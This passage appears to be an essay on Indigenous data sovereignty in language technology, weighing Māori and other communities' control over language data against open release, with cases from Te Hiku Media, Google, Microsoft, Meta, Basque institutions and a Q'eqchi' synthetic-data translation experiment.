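The claim that the Māori language belongs to Māori has legal support. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, notes that New Zealand law recognises the language as a *taonga*, or treasure, of the Māori people. The Treaty of Waitangi upholds Māori authority over such treasures. Ruckstuhl, in a New York University law journal, compares the taking of data with the colonial doctrine of *terra nullius*, which treated Indigenous land as belonging to no one. Ruckstuhl calls the modern version *datum nullius*.

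The claim that people will defer to models has the least evidence. The Waikato researchers use the phrase "ChatGPT reo" for text that is grammatical but culturally inauthentic, yet they tested openly available models, not ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have measured how often learners or officials treat a chatbot as an authority on Māori. Outsiders have shaped written Māori before. The standard dictionary began as the work of William Williams, a nineteenth-century missionary. But a company can change a model at any time without telling anyone, whereas a dictionary stays the same between editions and readers can check its entries.

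Ordinary privacy law does little to help communities control their language data because it protects individuals. A Māori journalist can agree to let a company use her articles, but the grammar and vocabulary that a model learns from them belong to everyone who speaks the language. Kukutai therefore describes Indigenous data sovereignty as mainly a matter of collective rights.

The best-known statement of those rights is the CARE principles, which a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted in November 2018, according to ELOKA, a data service for Arctic communities. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, helped develop them, as the University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* notes. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* gives these definitions, in slightly longer form:

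- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples must be able to benefit from the data.
- **Authority to control:** others must recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in the data and respect their authority over it.
- **Responsibility:** anyone who works with the data must explain how the work helps Indigenous peoples to govern themselves and to benefit as a group.
- **Ethics:** the welfare and rights of Indigenous peoples come first, from collecting the data to its last use.

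A company that scraped Māori text and gave away a good translator could plausibly claim to provide a collective benefit. It would still fail on authority to control, which is the issue in the dispute about fluent models.

The principles don't specify whom a developer should ask for consent. Te Mana Raraunga's principles from the same year, which the New Zealand polytechnic Wintec reproduces, require free, prior and informed consent and let Māori decide which data are restricted (*tapu*) and which are open (*noa*). But no single body can consent for every Māori speaker, and the text on the web comes from thousands of authors, many of them government departments.

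### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in Kaitaia, belongs to five tribes of New Zealand's Far North. Its archive holds thousands of hours of audio, including interviews with elders who are native speakers, according to its own *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022). According to Ka Wai Ola's *Faces of the Diaspora*, Te Hiku Media put recordings on its own website instead of YouTube because it did not want to hand its data to American companies. Google's terms give the company the right to make derivative works from uploaded material, which may include training AI on it.

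Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so in 2018 Te Hiku Media obtained public funding to build its own speech recognition system. About 2,500 people recorded speech for its tools in roughly ten days. A year later, its project was the only one led by a Māori community organisation to win a government data science grant. Its tools now include an online transcription service and a pronunciation app. In National Indigenous Times' *Teaching the machines to speak*, Te Hiku Media's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, describes families who listen to interviews and elders who say their prayers on its platform.

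Te Hiku Media calls itself the *kaitiaki* (guardian) of the recordings, not their owner. Its licence, based on *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), requires that any use respect the people the data came from and that any benefit go back to them. It doesn't release Māori data openly, and handles each request according to Māori custom. According to Kukutai, outside developers who want to connect to its language tools must sign a binding agreement not to use them for surveillance, for mining Māori data or for building collections of Māori text. Without the last condition, a company could run years of Māori television through the speech recogniser and train a language model on the transcripts.

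A New Zealand government lab adopted the licence as the default for cultural content, with Te Hiku Media's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz. Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five more licences based on it that incorporate the Treaty and customary rules of guardianship. But a licence binds only the people who accept it, and crawlers can collect data without anyone doing so. Kukutai pointed out in 2024 that New Zealand had no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act did not recognise collective privacy, which left Māori communities as their own best defence.

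Te Hiku Media's chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, is a Native Hawaiian and one of the best-known critics of large companies in this field. His slides for a 2022 talk, Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, contain three objections:

- Companies that get access to the data will profit from it, while the community gets "the privilege of being 'saved.'"
- Privileged groups may gain more from open data than the people it came from, so "open doesn't always work for us".
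- Collecting recordings for an open project such as Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, resembles the way collectors once put Indigenous artefacts in museums.

Mahelona also thinks it is insulting to call a language community "low-resource" while native speakers are still alive, and prefers "under-resourced". He returned to the subject this September in *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The discussion covered the problems caused when large companies bring their products to Indigenous languages, and research practices that start from communities' own goals.

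According to the Waikato report, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on a cluster of 16,000 processors costing $25,000 to $30,000 each, or at least $400 million for the processors alone. The Waikato team worked mostly with consumer graphics cards. If both have the same open collection of Māori text, only Meta can train a large model on it from scratch.

The objection that companies will profit is weaker, at least for the smallest languages, because few companies are likely to earn much from a translator for a language with a few thousand speakers. Mahelona's colleagues and supporters have often complained that large companies neglect small languages. According to an article on the 1619 Education site, only the most common languages have enough speakers and profit potential for large companies to collect their data. Meta's system for 1,600 languages suggests that this is no longer true,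 or that profit isn't the only motive.

### Working with the companies

Some Māori language advocates have chosen to work with large companies. Te Taka Keegan, a Waikato computer scientist and Māori language activist, spent time at Google researching translation tools for minority languages. Google Translate added Māori in December 2013. In its announcement, Google thanked Māori-speaking volunteers who had translated thousands of words and phrases. The company argued that an online presence keeps small languages relevant and encourages children to use them.

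Keegan's *Machine translation for te reo Māori* makes a stronger activist case. He accepts that a purist could tell people who want to understand Māori to learn it, but he thinks machine translation is most valuable from English into Māori. Cheap translation would put the language in places where it now never appears and make it a normal part of public life. Machines are also weakest in this direction, so the benefit depends on people correcting the output.

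Keegan reports a small study that Whitiaua Ropitini, a Waikato student, did in the months after the launch. Five of the six participants supported adding Māori to Google Translate and suggested that it raised the language's *mana*, or standing. All six noticed errors but thought the tool could help the language survive. They wanted Māori language supporters to lead the corrections.

The study's six participants are too few to represent Māori opinion, and they were judging a much older system than today's. Keegan's summary of their answers doesn't cover where Google's training text came from. Still, the study suggests that the two positions are closer than they look. The participants welcomed the tool and wanted Māori control of its quality, which a company could grant without giving up its model.

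From 2013, Microsoft tried a different arrangement, working with Māori language supporters to set up a charitable trust that would collect translated texts. Microsoft gave legal help but did not pay for a seat on the board. The plan was to let anyone researching te reo Māori, including Microsoft, use the collection. Two universities also gave sentence pairs for the translation system that a student, Jasmin Cairns, built with Microsoft's tools. The people who held the texts therefore knew who wanted to use them and could refuse.

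Offering a product in a language doesn't guarantee that people will use that version. Microsoft's Māori versions of Windows XP and Office 2003 required translating more than 900,000 words, but Māori-language schools used them less than expected, according to Keegan. He also reports that few translators adopted Google's toolkit.

Meta has the largest recent partnership. Its Language Technology Partner Program supplied 18 collections totaling about 1.4 million sentence pairs, which Alastruey and colleagues call extremely valuable. The collections vary in size but average about 78,000 pairs, well above the 40,000 at which translation quality clearly improved in the team's tests. Meta also paid professionals to translate about 2,200 sentences into each of 109 languages with little text.

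These contributions matter, but most of Meta's data came from other sources. The same training mix contained about 135 million synthetic sentences, nearly a hundred for every sentence pair from a partner, and Meta made most of them from crawled text. A partner can decide whether to share its own collection, but it has no say over the crawled text in its language.

### Basque public institutions

Basque speakers have less reason to fear that a foreign company will take over their language technology, because public and non-profit bodies in the Basque Country build much of it. Such bodies made the translators Itzuli and Elia. The Latxa models come from HiTZ, the language technology centre of the public University of the Basque Country, and anyone can download them. The Basque and Spanish governments have paid for part of this work.

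Te Hiku Media and HiTZ both receive public money but have opposite data policies. Te Hiku Media keeps its data under guardianship, while HiTZ publishes models and training text that any company can use. Political institutions help explain the difference. Most Basque speakers live in a region whose elected government promotes the language and funds the research. The New Zealand state also funds the Māori language, but it suppressed the language for decades, and Māori are a minority of its voters. Basque speakers in France are in a weaker position, since their language has no official status there and they cannot vote for the government that pays for the models.

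Basque control is also incomplete. Latxa is a version of Llama, so its users must accept Meta's conditions as well. The Waikato researchers had to give Meta a name and email address to download Llama 3. Llama 3.1 also required a date of birth, employer and job title. They note that the licence for Llama 2 does not meet the usual definition of open source. If Meta stopped releasing models, HiTZ could keep the ones it has but would need another company's model to build the next version.

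The Basque projects did not ask every author for permission either. The text behind Latxa comes partly from filtered web crawls, as Meta's does. But a public institution that voters can hold to account collects the text and publishes the result. This gives Basque speakers looser control than consent would, but it is much easier to organise.

### A translator built from dictionaries

Synthetic data can in principle spare a community from having its texts scraped. Chulzhanov, Eberhardt and Mukherjee (2026), in *Data Synthesis and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource NMT*, tried this for Q'eqchi', a Mayan language of Guatemala and Belize. They ruled out scraping any Q'eqchi' text and instead used dictionaries that communities had compiled. Some were publicly available, and others were provided directly with permission for machine learning research.

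Their program makes sentences in five steps:

1. It picks a sentence template, such as one with a verb, an object and a subject.
2. It works out which kinds of word can fill each gap.
3. It chooses words from the dictionaries, with common words more likely.
4. It adds the right endings and prefixes in Q'eqchi', English and Spanish.
5. It checks that the result follows the rules.

This produced about 900,000 training pairs, including the Q'eqchi' for "Their sister didn't float." The team had no body of Q'eqchi' text from which to count how common each word is, so the program estimates it from the translations:

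weight of a Q'eqchi' word = max(frequency of its English equivalent, frequency of its Spanish equivalent)

It then shifts some of the weight from the most common words to rare ones. Excluding scraped text therefore doesn't remove foreign influence, because English and Spanish usage determines which Q'eqchi' words get the most weight in training.

The team used the pairs to train mT5, Google's multilingual model, adjusting only 2.3 percent of its weights so that training would run on ordinary hardware. They trained a second version to label parts of speech and meanings as well. They tested both versions on new sentences from the same program and on a human-translated medical and legal glossary. The scores combine translation in both directions between Q'eqchi' and English and between Q'eqchi' and Spanish. A lower edit rate is better.

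| Model | Program's sentences: BLEU | chrF | Edit rate | Glossary: BLEU | chrF | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 42.0 | 59.7 | 41.5 | 0.59 | 12.5 | 94.4 |
| Translation and labels | 47.0 | 63.3 | 37.2 | 0.48 | 12.3 | 94.1 |

Both versions were useless on the glossary. Given a Q'eqchi' definition of perjury, the model wrote "She gives the snake to sixteen old ladies." Asked to translate an English sentence about a court hearing into Q'eqchi', it produced a sentence meaning that the judge lent the people's clerk. The verb, object and subject are in the right order for Q'eqchi', which Chulzhanov and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned the grammar but not the meaning.

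Neither score is a good measure of how well the system translates. The high one comes from sentences built on the same templates as the training data, so it mostly measures how well the model learned the program. Teaching the model to label words raised this score and lowered the other, which fits that explanation. The low score comes from specialist terms that the dictionaries did not contain, a mismatch the team admits is severe. Everyday sentences written by Q'eqchi' speakers would have been a fairer test. One sentence with good word order is also weak evidence that the model learned grammar. The experiment with grammar books was also limited by a small vocabulary.

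The team plans to have community volunteers correct machine translations, which would supply real text with the volunteers' consent. It has already published the code and the synthetic sentences for anyone to download. This lets Q'eqchi' speakers run the system themselves, but a company can also train on material derived from their dictionaries without asking them either.

### When a company makes its own text

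Synthetic data can also let a company avoid asking for permission. De Gibert and colleagues showed with GPT-4o that a large model can generate millions of training sentences cheaply. A company that wanted Māori training text could generate it the same way, without visiting a Māori website or signing Te Hiku Media's agreement. The model must have learned its Māori from text that people wrote, so the question of consent remains, but the source text is much harder to trace. A licence on the original recordings doesn't cover the new text unless the company made it with the licensed data or tools.

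The CARE principles were not written with machine-made text in mind, and they can be read in two ways. One reading counts only records made by Māori people as Māori data, which leaves out machine-made Māori. The other treats the language itself as the treasure, so the principles cover any text in it, whoever or whatever wrote it. The second reading fits the Māori argument better, because that argument is about authority over the language rather than over particular documents. But it would also cover a learner's homework or a tourist's phrasebook, and nobody proposes to require consent for those. A workable rule would probably depend on scale and purpose, such as whether a company makes text to train a system that others will rely on.

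How much control a community loses to synthetic data depends on the method. Forward translation needs no new Māori text. Back-translation, which generally worked better, starts from native text, so it makes a good collection of that text more valuable. A community that holds such a collection could translate it into English on its own computers, train its own translation system on the results, and set conditions for anyone else who wants to use the text.

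Te Hiku Media's archive may be large enough to be a useful source of text. At 130 words a minute, every 1,000 hours of speech contains about 7.8 million words, roughly ten times the length of the Bible. Transcription errors would have to be corrected, and some of the archive may be in English, but the transcripts would be far closer to everyday speech than government PDFs or theses.

### What control and openness cost

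Keeping data under community control lowers quality, by an amount that depends on what the community wants to build. The loss may be modest for a translation system. The back-translation experiments in Odia and Swahili needed only tens of thousands of native sentences, which many communities could assemble. A general assistant needs far more text and computing power, so a community would have to adapt a company's model. The Waikato trials show that this can achieve little when the models are small and data is scarce. The same researchers found OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, so good at Māori that they did not try to improve it, although it ran together two words of *ngā tama a Rangi* ("the sons of Rangi").

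Withholding good text can also make commercial systems worse for their users. If a company's training data includes poor translations but no native recordings, its system's Māori will tend to resemble the translations, and Māori users will be among those who read it. Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* similarly warns that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own people and stop it being passed on. It insists that data should not become a relic in a museum, so it aims for controlled use rather than secrecy.

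A community that publishes its language data openly gives up control that is hard to regain. It can change the terms of a tool that it runs, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It also loses bargaining power. A company that wants access to a private archive may agree to let speakers correct errors, choose regional forms or see how well the system works, but it does not need to agree to any of this to use text that it can download.

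Refusing consent now has little effect on text already on the web, because companies have copied it and some of their models can already produce Māori text. Control matters most for material that is still private, such as tribal recordings and unpublished manuscripts. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reports that Mahelona wants Native Hawaiians to take the first step by building their own AI from scratch, which would keep such material within their community from the start.

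The balance between control and open release also depends on what speakers lose when machine translation is poor. Almost all Māori speakers also read English, so a weak English–Māori translator seldom keeps anyone from understanding a doctor's instructions or a flood warning. They can wait for a system built on their own terms. In Malawi, where few people speak English, a Chichewa speaker may have no way to read an English document without machine translation. Withholding good Chichewa text to keep control of it would harm that reader much more, and a community in this position might reasonably prefer an open release, provided that its own speakers make the choice.
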